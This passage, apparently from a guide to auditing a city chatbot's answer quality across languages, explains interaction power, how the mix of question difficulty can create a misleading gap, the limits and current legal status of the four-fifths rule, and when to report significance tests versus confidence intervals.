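Detecting an interaction takes four times as many answers as detecting an overall gap of the same size, because the interaction estimate has four times the variance. With 800 answers per language, the audit has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall gap of 6 points. To have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 6 points, such as a gap of 3 points in one topic and 9 in the other, it would need about 3,200 answers per language.

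An interaction half that size, with gaps of 4.5 and 7.5 points, would require about 12,800. The title of Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) comes from this calculation, which assumes that a typical interaction is half as large as the main effect.

An earlier version, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), turns this into an exam question about a study with 80 percent power to detect a main effect. The study's power to detect an interaction half that size is only about 10 percent. Any statistically significant estimate would be at least 2.8 times as large as the true interaction, or would point in the wrong direction.

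An interaction's shape also affects how easy it is to detect. The journal article *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes effects that reverse, disappear or only weaken when a second factor changes. Weakening is the hardest to detect. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a study needed 100 participants to find an effect, and a new study would need 800 to show that a second factor weakens that effect by 70 percent.

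### A gap caused by the mix of questions

An overall gap can also appear when the chatbot does equally well in both languages on every kind of question. Matched prompts prevent this, but suppose the city saves money by instead grading 800 real conversations in each language from its records.

| Questions | English answers that pass | Spanish answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 576 of 640 (90%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
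| Hard | 96 of 160 (60%) | 384 of 640 (60%) |
| All | 672 of 800 (84%) | 528 of 800 (66%) |

The overall gap is 18 points, far too large to be due to chance, but there is no gap among easy questions or among hard ones. The overall gap arises because English speakers asked mostly easy questions and Spanish speakers mostly hard ones. If half the questions in each language were easy and half hard, the chatbot would score 75 percent in both languages, and the 90 percent interval for the gap would run from about −4 to 4 points.

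The city can conclude that its Spanish-speaking users get good answers less often, and that their rate of 66 percent is below its minimum of 70, but not that the chatbot handles Spanish worse than English. Better Spanish training data might therefore do little good, while better answers to hard questions would help Spanish speakers more than English speakers. Raising the score on hard questions from 60 to 70 percent would raise the Spanish total by 8 percentage points and the English total by 2.

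This explanation depends on how the city decides which questions are hard. Suppose staff call a question hard whenever the chatbot asks the user to clarify it, and the chatbot does this more often in Spanish. Some easy Spanish questions would then count as hard, and the adjustment could hide a real language gap. Staff should label the questions without seeing the chatbot's answers.

Knowing why the questions differ would also help. Spanish speakers may have more complicated cases, or they may have stopped using the chatbot for simple questions after getting poor answers. To test the chatbot itself, the auditor can translate a sample of the real questions in each direction and send the chatbot both versions.

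### The four-fifths rule and other ratios

A city official might prefer a simpler check, such as the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80 percent of the higher one. In the first result above, the Spanish score of 73 percent is 91 percent of the English score of 80 percent, so the chatbot passes. But if the official applied the rule to bad answers, which made up 27 percent of the Spanish answers and 20 percent of the English ones, the ratio would be 20/27, or 74 percent, and the chatbot would fail.

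If *E* is the English score in percent, a test on the ratio of good answers allows a gap of up to 0.2*E* points, and a test on the ratio of bad answers allows a gap of up to (100 − *E*)/4 points.

| English score | Largest gap allowed by the ratio of good answers | Largest gap allowed by the ratio of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 points | 1.25 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 12.5 points |
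| 20% | 4 points | 20 points |

If the English score is 20 percent, even a Spanish score of zero would pass a test that compares rates of bad answers. Raghavan and Kim make a similar point about hiring. An employer that selects 90 percent of white applicants and 73 percent of Black applicants satisfies the four-fifths rule, but one that selects 2 percent and 1.5 percent does not.

The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. In another of their examples, one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and a second hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated bias against men. Even the larger firm's difference has a p-value of about 0.10. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the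 rule often signalled adverse impact when there was no true difference between the groups.

The rule is a rule of thumb in the EEOC's guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 to help decide which employers to investigate. It has never been a legal test of discrimination. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. According to Raghavan and Kim, courts generally consider both the size of a difference and its statistical significance.

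Even the rule's role as official guidance is now in doubt. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of intent. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders dispute this, arguing that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined.

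OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding them, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan later went to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII, the employment law behind them, so workers could still sue over practices with unequal effects.

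The guidelines cover hiring and promotion, not public services. Title VI covers services that receive federal money, but in December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew the parts of its Title VI rules that dealt with unintentional disparate impact. A city can still use the four-fifths ratio as a rule of thumb for its chatbot, but passing it does not prove legal compliance.

### Tests or estimates

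Some statisticians would drop most of these tests and report only estimates with confidence intervals. They object, among other things, that a significance test checks whether the gap is exactly zero, which it almost never is. With 100,000 conversations in each language and scores near 80 percent, a gap of half a percentage point, too small for any resident to notice, would have a p-value of about 0.005.

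Another objection is that the 0.05 threshold turns small differences in the data into opposite conclusions. In the first result above, each topic had 146 passing Spanish answers out of 200 and a p-value of 0.10. Four fewer passing answers in one topic would have lowered its p-value to 0.036 and changed the conclusion from "no significant gap" to "significant gap". Many readers would take "no significant gap" to mean that there is no gap. They could easily make the same mistake with GPT-5.5's 7-point gap in ISD's election audit.

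The case for formal tests is strongest when someone has to make a decision, such as whether the city should close the phone line or keep it open. If the city has only an estimate of 7 points and an interval from 3 to 11, the chatbot's developer can argue that the gap may be as small as 3, and a critic can argue that it may be as large as 11. A rule that both sides accepted beforehand settles the dispute and limits how often the city will wrongly close the line.

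Reporting confidence intervals instead of p-values does not solve the problem of searching through several comparisons. Many readers just check whether an interval includes zero, which amounts to a significance test. And if the auditor highlights the worst of five languages, that language's interval is as misleading as its p-value.

An analyst can adjust the estimates instead of correcting p-values. Mixed-effects models pull extreme scores towards the average, which for Arabic in the survey would raise the estimate from 71 percent to about 74 to 76, depending on the method. This suits a city that cares more about having a realistic estimate for every language than about listing which languages pass or fail.

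For this audit, it makes sense to use formal tests, including the topic check, for the decision about the phone line, and to report everything else as estimates with intervals. The auditor should publish all the estimates, not just the significant ones, and say which comparisons were in the plan.

| Pattern | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A gap overall, but no significant gap in any topic | Spanish answers are worse on average; single topics are uncertain | Look for a shared cause, and ask more questions on the most important topic |
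| No significant difference across languages, but one language looks weak | A warning about that language, or a finding if the plan named it | Retest it with new questions |
| No gap overall, but opposite gaps in two topics | Equal averages, but unequal service within topics | Check the questions, repeat both topics and fix the worse service |
| A gap overall, but none among easy or hard questions | Spanish-speaking users get fewer good answers because they ask harder questions | Improve answers to hard questions, and test matched versions |
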